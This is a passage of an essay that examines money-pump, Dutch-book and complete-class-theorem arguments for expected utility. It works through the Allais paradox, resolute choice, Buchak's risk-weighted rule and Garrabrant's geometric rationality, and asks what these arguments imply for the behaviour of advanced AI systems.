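- The conditional ticket costs $0.70 and pays $1 if the candidate wins and raises taxes. If the candidate loses, the buyer gets the $0.70 back.
- The joint ticket costs $0.20 and pays $1 if the candidate wins and raises taxes.

The bookmaker sells the person ten win tickets and ten conditional tickets, and buys ten joint tickets. The bookmaker's profit is as follows:

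| What happens | Win tickets | Conditional tickets | Joint tickets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate loses | +$6 | $0 | −$2 | +$4 |
| The candidate wins, no tax rise | +$6 − $10 | +$7 | −$2 | +$1 |
| The candidate wins and raises taxes | +$6 − $10 | +$7 − $10 | −$2 + $10 | +$1 |

The scheme works because the person has put two prices on the same thing. For $0.42 they could buy seven tenths of a win ticket. If the candidate wins, it pays $0.70, which buys a conditional ticket. If the candidate loses, it pays nothing. This package pays out in the same cases as the joint ticket, which they are selling for $0.20. By selling seven win tickets instead of ten, the bookmaker would make $2.20 in every case. A bookmaker can guarantee a profit unless the joint price equals the product of the other two.

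### What the bets assume

These examples assume that the person buys and sells at the same price. Yudkowsky imagines a reader asking what sort of "crazy bookie" would do that, and points out that it would be unwise in practice, since anyone eager to trade may know something you don't. Suppose instead that someone will pay up to $0.45 for a ticket on either side of a coin but will sell one only for $0.55 or more. Buying a ticket on each side costs them at most $0.90 and brings in $1, while selling one on each side brings in at least $1.10 and costs $1. Neither pair of trades guarantees a loss, yet this person has no single probability for heads. Assuming a single price for buying and selling plays the same role in this argument as assuming completeness does in arguments about preferences.

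Dutch books also assume that the values of bets add up. The person with the coin may be willing to pay $0.60 for a heads ticket and $0.70 for a tails ticket when considering each on its own. But once they hold the heads ticket, buying the tails ticket would guarantee a loss, so they could decline. *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* explicitly assumes that the agent values each contract independently of its other contracts and of how much money it has. Real people often violate this, like Bales's traveler who needs her last £4 for the bus. The decision theory essay treats money and contracts as imaginary devices for questioning an agent, so its argument depends on whether the hypothetical questions are compelling. Yudkowsky similarly treats a Dutch book as shorthand for a longer argument that assumes only that the agent prefers more apples to fewer.

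His coin example, though, depends on that longer argument. He starts from someone who already multiplies utilities by numbers and adds them up, and shows only that the numbers must sum to 1. Someone whose betting prices obey all the laws of probability could still prefer oranges to apples, apples to plums and plums to oranges. Neither Dutch book would expose this cycle, because the tickets pay only in money. The axioms about preferences therefore need separate money-pump arguments.

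### The order of Gustafsson's arguments

Gustafsson defends the axioms in a fixed order, and the later arguments use the results of the earlier ones:

| Requirement | Earlier results it relies on | Does the agent lose for certain? |
|---|---|---|
| No cycles | None | Yes |
| Completeness | None | Yes |
| Transitivity | Completeness | Yes |
| Independence | Completeness, transitivity | Yes |
| Continuity | Completeness, transitivity, independence | No |

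An objection to completeness therefore also threatens three other axioms. If it succeeds, only the ban on cycles, including cycles that contain some indifference, and a weaker form of independence survive. The weaker form says that an agent that prefers A to B must not prefer a chance of B to an equal chance of A when the rest of the gamble is the same. The agent may still be indifferent between the two gambles or have a preferential gap between them. This is enough for a pump against the Allais preferences, but *Money-Pump Arguments* makes clear that it is too weak to yield expected utility even when the other three axioms hold.

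The most basic premise of all the money pumps is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free. The pumps for every requirement except continuity also use backward induction and decision-tree separability, and the argument for continuity depends on both indirectly because it relies on the earlier axioms. Gustafsson also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force a violation of rationality in any possible situation, even one that never arises. He says outright that he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. The coherence argument about AI cannot rely on this premise about merely possible situations, because its proponents have to show which trades AI systems will actually face or prepare for.

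Critics often complain that money pumps prove too much, because they also work against agents whose preferences nobody would criticize. In one example, you receive an endless series of offers, each adding to the money you have gained so far. You can stop whenever you like and keep the money, but if you accept every offer, you must return it all and pay a penalty. Anyone who prefers more money seems bound to accept each offer, and so to lose. Gustafsson replies that backward induction cannot require accepting every offer. If it required you to accept all the later offers, accepting the first would lead to the penalty, so you should refuse the first.

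You do miss out on free money wherever you stop, so he has to distinguish missing a sure gain from paying for what you could have kept, and count only the second as irrational. This reply matters less for AI systems, which will face only finitely many offers.

### Continuity and the fixed penny

*Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* derives a version of Jeffrey's theory from immunity to a broad class of money pumps and Dutch books. The resulting probabilities and utilities can include infinitely large or infinitely small quantities as well as ordinary real numbers, which the continuity axiom would rule out. For example, an agent that regards death as infinitely worse than a bad dinner can meet all of the essay's requirements.

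The fixed penny that Bales describes can be derived as follows. Suppose that such an agent prefers a mediocre meal (B) to any gamble between a good meal (A) and death (C). If it prefers A to B by some margin, it also prefers "A minus a penny" to B and therefore, by transitivity, to every such gamble. So if it starts with a gamble that gives A with a 90% chance and C otherwise, it will pay a penny to get A for certain. It will pay at least a penny however small the chance of death is.

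Bales calls this "quasi-exploitability" because each penny the agent pays buys it a lower risk of the outcome it most wants to avoid. Gustafsson concedes that this is only "almost a money-pump argument", but still considers the behavior irrational because an exploiter can collect a fixed sum while giving up almost nothing. One reply is that the agent may care infinitely more about one outcome than another. Gustafsson answers that it should then pay any finite sum for the slightest change in the odds, which looks fanatical.

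An agent can be fanatical without defeating its own goals. If it spends all its money on tiny reductions in the risk of death, it may never enjoy a good meal, but it gets something it values more than the money. Calling this a failure means judging the agent's priorities, which coherence arguments were supposed to avoid. Bales doubts that advanced AI systems would necessarily avoid quasi-exploitation, and it is hard to see why pressure to be competent would remove a disposition that serves the agent's own goals.

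The continuity axiom may matter little for predicting behavior. Someone who pays a penny to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk of death might be violating continuity, or might satisfy it and value their life at more than $10 billion. An observer who has seen only finitely many such payments cannot tell which.

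## The complete class theorem

Money pumps and Dutch books rely on hypothetical trades. Abram Demski's *Complete Class* (2018) considers this a serious flaw, because an agent that cares only about results has no reason to change its decisions over trades that nobody will offer. His own *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* had relied on such arguments. Demski prefers the complete class theorem, which concerns the decision the agent actually faces and needs no bookmaker. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky also points to the theorem as "the real argument" that agents need expected utility.

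The theorem comes from statistics. In the 1940s the mathematician Abraham Wald was studying how to turn data into decisions without knowing beforehand how likely each hypothesis is. A prior is a probability distribution over the hypotheses, held before seeing the data. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) considered all the policies that are best for some prior, and showed that under weak conditions a statistician loses nothing by choosing from them. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) develops a general theory. A "complete class", a term unrelated to the completeness axiom, is a set of policies such that for every policy outside the set, some policy inside it is better.

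### States, policies and payoffs

A decision problem consists of the states the world might be in, the observations the agent might make, and the actions it can take. A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible observation. Its payoff in a state is its average utility if that state is the actual one. Calculating this payoff requires the probability of each observation in that state, but not the probability of the state itself.

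*Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, a set of course notes from the University of Washington, has a good example. Someone draws a ball from one of two urns, and the agent sees its color and guesses which urn it came from. Urn 1 holds 10 red balls, 20 blue and 70 green. Urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. A wrong guess costs 10 if the ball came from urn 1 and 6 if it came from urn 2. Leaving randomization aside, there are eight policies:

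| Colors on which the agent guesses urn 1 | Expected loss if it was urn 1 | Expected loss if it was urn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 |
| Blue | 8 | 2.4 |
| Red | 9 | 2.4 |
| Red, blue | 7 | 4.8 |
| Red, green | 2 | 3.6 |
| Blue, green | 1 | 3.6 |
| All | 0 | 6 |

For example, an agent that guesses urn 1 only when the ball is green will be wrong 30% of the time if the ball came from urn 1, for an expected loss of 3. If the ball came from urn 2, the agent will be wrong 20% of the time, for an expected loss of 1.2.

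This policy does better for both urns than "blue", "red" or "red, blue". The policy "red, green" does worse than "blue, green" for urn 1 and equally well for urn 2. Four policies remain, and each is best for some range of priors. If the prior probability of urn 1 is below about 0.15, the agent should always guess urn 2. Between 0.15 and 0.55, it should guess urn 1 only on green. Between 0.55 and 0.71, it should guess urn 1 on green or blue, and above 0.71 on every color. No prior makes any of the other four policies best.

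### The theorem for finite problems

One policy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. It strictly dominates the other if it does better in every state. Rougier (2015), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, gives the precise theorem for problems with finitely many states, observations and actions. If the agent can also randomize among policies, then:

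- No available policy weakly dominates a given policy if and only if the given policy maximizes expected utility for some prior that gives every state a positive probability.

There is a companion result for strict dominance:

- No available policy strictly dominates a given policy if and only if the given policy maximizes expected utility for some prior, which may give some states a probability of zero.

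Suppose one policy has payoffs of 10 and 0 in two states, written (10, 0), and another has payoffs (10, 5). The second policy weakly dominates the first but doesn't strictly dominate it. An agent that is certain of the first state is indifferent between them, so (10, 0) is among the best policies for that prior. If the agent gives the second state any positive probability, (10, 5) has the higher expected payoff.

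Half of the theorem is easy to prove. Suppose a policy maximizes expected utility under a prior that gives every state positive probability, and another policy weakly dominates it. The other policy does better in at least one state and worse in none, so its expected utility is higher, which contradicts the assumption that the first policy was best.

The other half depends on randomization. Suppose three policies have payoffs (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) in two possible states. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but flipping a fair coin to choose between them gives an expected payoff of 5 in each state, and (5, 5) dominates (4, 4). No prior makes (4, 4) best, either. If the first state has probability p, the first two policies have expected payoffs of 10p and 10(1−p), and at least one of these is 5 or more.

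If the policy that paid (4, 4) pays (6, 6) instead, no mixture of the first two policies can match it in both states, because the payoffs of every such mixture add up to 10. The (6, 6) policy is best whenever 10p and 10(1−p) are both at most 6, which means for any p from 0.4 to 0.6.

### From a separating line to a prior

The general proof is geometric. Each policy is a point on a graph, with its payoff in the first state on the horizontal axis and its payoff in the second on the vertical axis. Randomizing between two policies gives the points on the straight line between them, so the attainable points form a region with no dents or holes.

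Choose a policy that no other policy dominates, such as (6, 6). Any point that dominated it would lie above it, to its right, or both, and none of those points is attainable. Because the attainable region and the dominating region don't overlap, we can draw a straight line through (6, 6) with one on each side. The line has an equation of the form

w₁x + w₂y = c

Neither weight can be negative, because the line would then cut through the dominating region. We can therefore scale the weights to add up to 1 and treat them as probabilities. Every point on the line then has the same expected utility, c, and no attainable point has more. So (6, 6) maximizes expected utility for this prior. Because (6, 6) is a corner, the line can pivot there without cutting into the attainable region, which gives the whole range of prior probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6. With more than two states, a plane or its higher-dimensional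 counterpart replaces the line.

A horizontal or vertical line would give one of the states zero weight. If there are finitely many policies before randomizing, the region has straight edges, and we can always choose a tilted line at an undominated point. If the region is curved, we sometimes can't. Demski originally overlooked this, and a commenter called jessicata supplied a counterexample. In the counterexample, an agent must state a probability that a coin will land heads, and its penalty is the square of its error. Always answering zero is undominated, because every other answer does worse if the coin lands tails. But an agent that gives heads any positive probability q does best by answering q, so zero is the best answer only under a prior that gives heads zero weight.

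### Infinite problems

The coin example has two states but infinitely many possible answers. With infinitely many states, an undominated policy may not be best for any prior. Suppose an agent measures an unknown quantity with an instrument whose errors follow a bell curve, and the penalty is again the squared error. Reporting the reading unchanged is undominated. An agent with a bell-shaped prior would report a value between the reading and what it had expected. A wider prior makes this adjustment smaller, but the adjustment would vanish only if the prior were spread evenly over an infinite line, which is impossible for a probability distribution.

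Statisticians can extend the theorem by admitting limits of priors, but the larger class includes some dominated policies. One such policy is to report three or more unrelated readings unchanged, and Charles Stein found an estimator that dominates it. According to Johnstone (2019), in *Larry Brown's Work on Admissibility*, Brown showed that this happens generally in three or more dimensions.

Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, restored the exact match by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If the agent can randomize, a policy is undominated exactly when it is best, among the ordinary policies, for a prior that gives every state at least an infinitesimal probability. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*,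 showed that if the states form a compact space (roughly, one that includes its edges and doesn't run off to infinity) and payoffs vary continuously, a policy is best for some ordinary prior exactly when no alternative beats it by a fixed margin in every state.

### The hospital budget

The same geometry explains why Yudkowsky's hospital administrator, Robert, who wants only to save lives, behaves as though he put a price on each one. If he can fund any fraction of a project, he can blend two spending plans just as an agent can mix two policies, so the attainable combinations of unspent money and lives saved form a convex region. The plan that saves the most lives is on the edge of that region. The slope of a line touching the region there is an exchange rate between lives and dollars, which is a price per life. Robert funds every project that saves lives for less than this price and rejects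 every project that costs more per life.

In Yudkowsky's example, Robert might accept every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and reject every option that costs more than $600,000, with no options in between. His choices then fit a price of $510,000 or $590,000 per life equally well, just as (6, 6) fits a range of priors.

The result weakens when projects are all or nothing. Suppose Robert has $10 million and three projects to choose from:

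| Project | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 million | 18 | $333,000 |
| B | $5 million | 14 | $357,000 |
| C | $5 million | 13 | $385,000 |

Robert's best plan is to fund B and C, which saves 27 lives. If he funded A, he couldn't afford either of the others. So he is right to reject the project with the lowest cost per life saved, and no single price per life explains his choices. If he could fund fractions of projects, he would choose A and four fifths of B, saving 29.2 lives on average, and a single price would explain his choices again. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his result holds only for options that are small or granular enough, but both of his examples involve a project that Robert can't afford at the time. Here Robert could afford A and should still turn it down. The problem becomes smaller when each project is a small part of the budget.

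Randomization plays the same role for policies as fractional funding does for budgets. An agent that cannot randomize can choose (4, 4) over (10, 0) and (0, 10) without choosing a dominated policy, even though no prior makes (4, 4) best.

Alice's fruit trades were wasteful because they fit no single rate of exchange. But Carlsmith points out that, even when everything is divisible, a rate can change with the agent's holdings without any waste. Someone with a cellar full of apples may reasonably value another apple less than someone with only one. Avoiding waste requires consistent rates of exchange at the margin, but deriving a utility function over everything the agent might own takes a further argument.

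The weights can also represent things other than beliefs. If Robert cares separately about saving children and saving the elderly, the separating line gives the value he places on one relative to the other. Demski replaces the states with people who must make a decision together. A choice that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off then maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, where the weights measure how much each person counts. This result closely resembles a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that supports utilitarianism.

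### How little the theorem asks of the prior

Since any prior will do, even a policy chosen without one can pass the test. A minimax policy minimizes the worst expected loss across the states. In the urn problem, a minimax agent guesses urn 1 on green, urn 2 on red, and urn 1 with probability 9/22 on blue. Its expected loss is 24/11, or about 2.18, whichever urn the ball came from. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* shows that this policy is also one of the best for an agent that gives urn 1 a probability of 6/11. In every finite problem, a minimax policy is one of the best for some prior. A policy that did better in every state would have a smaller worst loss, so no policy strictly dominates a minimax policy, and such a prior therefore exists by the second version of the theorem.

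The prior of 6/11 depends on the penalties as well as the contents of the urns. If the penalty for missing urn 1 doubles to 20, the minimax agent guesses urn 1 on blue with probability 3/4, and the matching prior for urn 1 falls to 3/8. Only the penalty has changed, so an observer who took these priors for beliefs would wrongly conclude that the agent had changed its mind about the urns.

The theorem is more demanding when we combine the two problems. Suppose the agent makes one guess at each set of penalties, each after a separate draw from the same urn, and plays minimax each time. Its total expected loss is 5.18 for either urn. Suppose instead that, after drawing blue, it guessed urn 1 about 16% of the time at the lower penalty, rather than 41%, and always at the higher penalty. Its total would fall to 4.68 for urn 1 and stay at 5.18 for urn 2. The original pair of policies is dominated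 because no single prior fits both. The agent could have avoided this by applying minimax to both guesses together.

The theorem also doesn't require an agent to use the probabilities it already has. Carlsmith describes a farmer who cares only about apples. On a normal farm, planting apples yields ten apples and planting carrots yields none. On a weird farm, planting carrots yields five apples and planting apples yields none. A farmer who is 99% sure that the farm is normal expects 9.9 apples from planting apples and 0.05 from planting carrots. Planting carrots is still undominated, because no other option yields as many apples on the weird farm.

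If the list of states is long enough, almost any policy is undominated. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a person stabs a pencil into their own eye. If one possible state contains gods who give their greatest reward for exactly this, no other policy dominates it. The theorem therefore restricts behavior only to the extent that something else restricts the possible states and their payoffs.

Knowing that a policy is dominated also doesn't tell an agent what to do instead. In the urn problem, "red, green" is dominated and "none" is not, but switching from "red, green" to "none" would raise the expected loss from 2 to 10 if the ball came from urn 1. Rougier (2017) observes in *Statistical Decision Theory*, a later version of his notes, that statisticians can defend a dominated method on the grounds that nobody knows which method dominates it, though he advises against using this defence with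 a client. The same problem limits the claim that competitive pressure will remove dominated strategies from AI systems, since developers can switch to a better policy only if they or their tools can find one.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem starts from payoffs that are already utilities. Each outcome in each state has a real number, so the agent can compare any two outcomes in that state, and its comparisons never form a cycle. The theorem therefore assumes completeness and transitivity, and can't be evidence for either. Yudkowsky proposes a separate money pump argument for completeness to try to fill this gap.

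Randomization brings in a further assumption, that the agent already judges gambles with known odds by their expected utility. A coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) pays either 10 or nothing in each state, with equal chances, and treating it as worth 5 relies on this assumption. If the payoffs were apples, a cautious person might prefer four apples for certain. Carlsmith says the theorem is about not throwing away expected utility. It extends expected utility from coins and dice to questions like whether it will rain, where nobody has supplied the odds, but it doesn't justify using expected utility for coins and dice.

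Demski tries to remove some of these assumptions. The easiest to drop is the assumption that observations have given probabilities. If a thermometer might be wrong, "zero degrees with a reading of one" can be a separate state from "zero degrees with a reading of zero", and each state then determines its observation. To avoid assuming utilities, Demski begins with a ranking in each state and applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to each state separately. The theorem still requires each ranking to be complete.

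It also leaves the unit of utility in each state arbitrary, and the prior depends on the units. If we double every payoff in the first state of the earlier example, the three policies' payoffs become (20, 0), (0, 10) and (12, 6). The agent's choices haven't changed, but the third policy is now best for probabilities of the first state between 0.25 and about 0.43 instead of between 0.4 and 0.6. To interpret the prior as the agent's beliefs, we need some way to compare utilities across states.

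Demski sketches a way to avoid assuming probabilities for the coin flips by making the result of each flip part of the state. He suggests that independence would then follow from avoiding dominated policies, because the agent could fix any violation with a change that helps in some state and hurts in none. But this requires the agent to value what it gets on tails regardless of what it would have got on heads. Someone might mind getting nothing on tails more if heads would have paid a fortune. For that person, "nothing on tails" has no fixed payoff, so policies cannot be compared state by state.

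## Independence and whether forgone options may count

Independence is the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never changes which of the two an agent prefers. Someone who minds getting nothing on tails because heads would have paid a fortune may be violating it, and many people violate it in the Allais paradox. The money pump against them works only if an agent must ignore what would have happened had an earlier chance event gone the other way.

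### The Allais case

The economist Maurice Allais published the problem in 1953. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* contains a simplified version with two pairs of gambles:

- 1A: $1 million for certain.
- 1B: a 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.
- 2A: a 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- 2B: a 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Most people choose 1A from the first pair and 2B from the second. No utility function fits both choices. Let u₀, u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Choosing 1A requires

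u₁ > 0.9u₅ + 0.1u₀

and choosing 2B requires

0.45u₅ + 0.55u₀ > 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₀

Subtracting 0.5u₀ from both sides of the second line and doubling the result gives 0.9u₅ + 0.1u₀ > u₁, which contradicts the first line. The second pair is the first pair with every chance of winning halved, as if a coin flip decided whether the person got to play.

An expected utility maximizer can choose either A twice or B twice. Choosing 1B over 1A trades a tenth of the value of the first million for nine tenths of the value of the other four. Yudkowsky therefore advises asking whether another $4 million would improve your life at least one-ninth as much as the first million, and choosing B both times if it would. He grants that certainty can be valuable when it helps people plan, but in his version the gamble takes place within a minute, which leaves no time to plan.

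Yudkowsky turns the common choices into a loss by imagining a switch with two settings, A and B, that starts at A. A host will flip a coin. On heads the player gets nothing, and on tails the player gets 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. Before the flip, the player is choosing between 2A and 2B, and so pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the player is now choosing between 1A and 1B, and pays another penny to move the switch back to A. The player has then spent two cents to return the switch to where it started. If the coin lands heads, the player has spent one cent for nothing, so leaving the switch alone would have been better either way.

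### Three ways to face the switch

The player pays the second penny only if they choose after the flip as if the coin had never been uncertain. The premise behind this is decision-tree separability, which holds that only what an agent can still reach may affect its choice. After tails, the player can no longer reach the heads branch, so the premise requires them to ignore it. *Money-Pump Arguments* also uses this premise against the taxi passenger who sticks to a plan.

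Even with this premise, the switch exploits only players who don't look ahead. A myopic chooser treats each offer as if it were the only one and loses the two cents. A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction to foresee moving the switch back after tails, realizes that the first penny would buy nothing, and leaves the switch at A. A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, paying one penny for B and staying there. That penny buys a gamble the player prefers.

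The sophisticated chooser has saved money but ends up with 2A while preferring 2B. One of Gustafsson's pumps, restated with the switch, exploits this. The switch starts at B, and before the coin flip the host offers to lock it there for a penny. If the player refuses and the coin lands tails, they can move the switch to A for free. The sophisticated chooser knows they would do so, so they treat refusing the lock as choosing 2A and pay the penny. They end up with 2B minus a penny, when they could have had 2B for free by never touching the switch.

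| Chooser | Switch starts at A, each move costs a penny | Switch starts at B, the lock costs a penny |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Pays to move to B, then pays to move back after tails | Refuses the lock, then moves to A after tails |
| Sophisticated | Leaves the switch at A | Pays for the lock |
| Resolute | Pays one penny for B and stays there | Refuses the lock and leaves the switch at B |

Only the resolute chooser gets through both games without paying for something that was available for free.

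Allais's original gambles need a different pump. In his first pair, people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In his second, they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose a fair coin decides which pair matters, and the player starts with the less attractive gamble in each. Whichever way the coin lands, the player would pay two cents to swap. But the overall chances are 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing, with or without the swaps. A player who foresees this will pay the host one cent in advance to go away. This pump also assumes that the player prefers a gamble to one with the same chances and slightly worse prizes.

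The philosopher Alexander Pruss makes a similar argument from regret in *Independence axiom* (2023). He considers someone who prefers M to L and N to K, but who prefers a coin flip between L and K to a flip between M and N. However the coin lands, this person will wish they had chosen the other flip, and would pay to switch. Pruss calls the argument fairly convincing but denies that rationality requires independence. He agreed with a reader who suggested that anyone who rejects expected utility has to accept some regrets, and that this might be defensible for one-off gambles with extreme stakes.

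### Hammond's defense and two replies

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond defended separability by arguing that choices should depend only on their consequences. If a missed chance matters to an agent, it belongs in the description of the outcome. Once the descriptions include everything that matters, a player who has seen the coin land tails faces the same outcomes, with the same chances, as someone offered the first pair without a coin, so the two should choose alike. Hammond also assumed that a rational agent carries out its plans. A player who prefers 1A will choose it after tails, so the only plan this player can carry out is to choose A. That rules out preferring 2B before the flip, and independence follows.

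*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay posted on LessWrong in March 2026, points out that Hammond's two assumptions imply independence but aren't necessary for avoiding exploitation. An agent that carries out its plans can reject separability and still avoid the money pumps. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this position, known as resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

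The economist Mark Machina replied in 1989 that appealing to separability begs the question. People who violate independence care about how the chances in different branches combine, so requiring them to ignore the heads branch after the coin lands tails assumes that they are wrong. On his view, a risk someone has already run can affect what they want next, much as a meal they have already eaten can.

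Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but would rather flip a coin than hand it to either. Abigail wins the flip. If the mother considered only the options still open to her, she would want to flip again. Instead she gives Abigail the treat, which seems rational. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" are different outcomes, and her preferences do not violate separability.

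This answer works for the mother because fairness is a reasonable thing to care about. It does not show that the Allais player has to ignore the heads branch, because whether a player can reasonably care about that branch is the point in dispute.

### Gustafsson against resolute choice

Gustafsson replies to McClennen mainly by asking what a resolute player is doing after tails, when the switch is at B and the player can move it to A for free. He considers several answers and rejects each.

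The player might prefer A and stay at B anyway. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to act against one's all-things-considered preference at the moment of choice. The plan made sense when the player adopted it, but it no longer serves the player's ends.

The player might instead have changed preferences on adopting the plan, and now prefer B. But if the player has to give up the original preferences to avoid exploitation, the pump has shown that something was wrong with them. Or perhaps adopting the plan makes it impossible to move the switch. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since people can abandon their plans. It would also amount to a free lock, which the game doesn't include. If the game did include one, the host could charge for it.

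Gustafsson rejects the defence that the player simply cares about sticking to plans, because having made a plan is no reason to follow it once the original reasons for it are gone. He also thinks it is a mistake to care about having missed a free gamble, because that loss is a sunk cost. He considers a weaker policy of following a plan unless one prefers to abandon it. This policy can't help the player, who prefers 1A to 1B, but it matters more for agents with preferential gaps.

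None of these objections shows that the resolute player loses anything. They rely on a view about what makes a choice rational at a given moment, whereas the coherence argument was supposed to rely only on the fact that capable systems avoid pointless losses. A developer could build a system that makes a plan once and then carries it out. Such a system could violate independence without ever paying for something it could have had for free.

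It is also unclear in what sense this system acts against its preferences. A commenter on the 2026 essay asked how a player who chooses 1B after tails can be said to prefer 1A. Another replied that the player would choose 1A in a one-off choice between the two. If preferences are dispositions to choose, as Bales proposes, the player has one disposition for the one-off decision and another for the decision after the coin flip. These dispositions conflict only if the two decisions count as the same, as they do under the separability premise.

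But another commenter objected that resolute choice gives special importance to the time when the agent settles on its plan. The starting point is obvious in the switch game. But a system that has been running for years has seen the results of thousands of chance events, and its choice between 1A and 1B could depend on how many of them it still takes into account.

### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

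The philosopher Lara Buchak has worked out a detailed alternative to expected utility in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Her rule starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. For a gamble with outcomes x₁, x₂ and x₃, from worst to best, the value is

u(x₁) + r(p₂) · [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃) · [u(x₃) − u(x₂)]

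Here p₂ is the chance of getting x₂ or better, and p₃ is the chance of getting x₃. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p for every p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r(p) is lower than p for every p between 0 and 1, the agent gives less weight to improvements it might not get than it would under expected utility.

Suppose r(p) = (p + p²)/2, and the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 0.86 and 1. An expected utility maximizer with these utilities would choose 1B and 2B. The table compares Buchak's rule for this r with the same rule for r(p) = p²:

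| Gamble | Value if r(p) = (p + p²)/2 | Value if r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1B | 0.855 | 0.81 |
| 2A | 0.375 × 0.86 = 0.3225 | 0.25 × 0.86 = 0.215 |
| 2B | 0.32625 | 0.2025 |

With the first function, the agent chooses 1A and 2B, as most people do. With the second, it chooses 1A and 2A. Changing the utilities wouldn't help the second function, because reducing both chances by the same factor also reduces their squares by equal factors, so the ratio between the two gambles' values is the same in each pair. Caution about risk is therefore not enough to produce the pattern in Yudkowsky's version, though it can be in Allais's original. If the utility of $1 million is 0.8, an agent with r(p) = p² values the certain million at 0.8 and the alternative at about 0.786. It values the 10% chance of $5 million at 0.01 and the 11% chance of $1 million at 0.0097.

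Buchak's rule doesn't lead to dominated choices in one-off decisions. Gustafsson notes that Buchak accepts stochastic dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a better chance of reaching some level.

The disadvantage appears when choices come in sequence. In the game with the lock, a sophisticated agent with the first function values 2B at 0.32625 before the flip, but knows that it would switch to 1A after tails, which would leave it with 2A at 0.3225. It will therefore give up as much as 0.00375 in utility for the lock, about 1/230 of the utility of the first million. For the same reason, it would give up some utility to set the switch before learning how the coin lands, even if it could wait and find out for free. An expected utility maximizer never gives up utility to avoid free information,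 unless having the information changes the outcomes themselves.

Buchak and others reply that a plan isn't available to an agent that can't rely on itself to carry it out. On this view, paying for the lock is the best the agent can do. Gustafsson agrees that paying is sensible given the agent's preferences, but objects that only those preferences make the free plan unavailable. The agent could avoid paying by being resolute, but a defender of the rule would then have to answer Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice.

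### Copies and couples

Some researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, have doubted independence for other reasons. Wei Dai (2009), in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, observes that the axiom makes sense when the probabilities concern which possible world is actual, because only one of these worlds is real and what happens in the others shouldn't matter. But an agent can also be uncertain about which of two places it occupies within a single world, and then what happens in both places is real.

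Dai gives an example in which an experimenter copies someone during sleep. The original and the copy wake up in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. The aim is for at least one of them to get a vaccine that works, so both should press C. But neither knows which of the two they are, so to each of them C looks like a coin flip between A and B. Independence implies that a coin flip between two options can't be better than both.

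The example refutes independence only if "I get vaccine A" is a complete outcome. Dai acknowledges that an outcome could instead describe what happens to both people. Button C then guarantees one vaccine of each kind, and the apparent coin flip disappears. The example then doesn't refute the axiom, but the probability of being the original no longer affects the decision.

In the comments on the post, Vladimir Nesov argued that the problem extends to every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds could in effect trade with one another. A skeptic replied that anyone who finds interactions between possible futures has described those futures wrongly. Dai later said that this discussion helped lead to updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses one policy to cover every situation it might face and doesn't reconsider the policy as it learns which situation it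 is in.

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, rejects independence outright as part of a view he calls geometric rationality. His main example is a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options, they would move to Boston. But Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job in California, which he would like much more than either city. They decide to move to Atlanta if the job falls through, because Bob's chance at California already gave him most of the expected benefit.

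Garrabrant's rule first works out each person's expected utility and then takes the geometric mean of the results. With two people who count equally, this ranks options by the product of their expected utilities. The following numbers fit his story:

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| California | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.361 |
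| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.344 |

Garrabrant's couple prefer Boston to Atlanta in a direct choice, but prefer Atlanta when each city is mixed with the same chance of California. If Bob doesn't get the job and someone offers to change their destination from Atlanta to Boston for a penny, a couple who reconsidered from scratch would pay. Garrabrant's couple refuse because they still give weight to the worlds in which Bob got the job.

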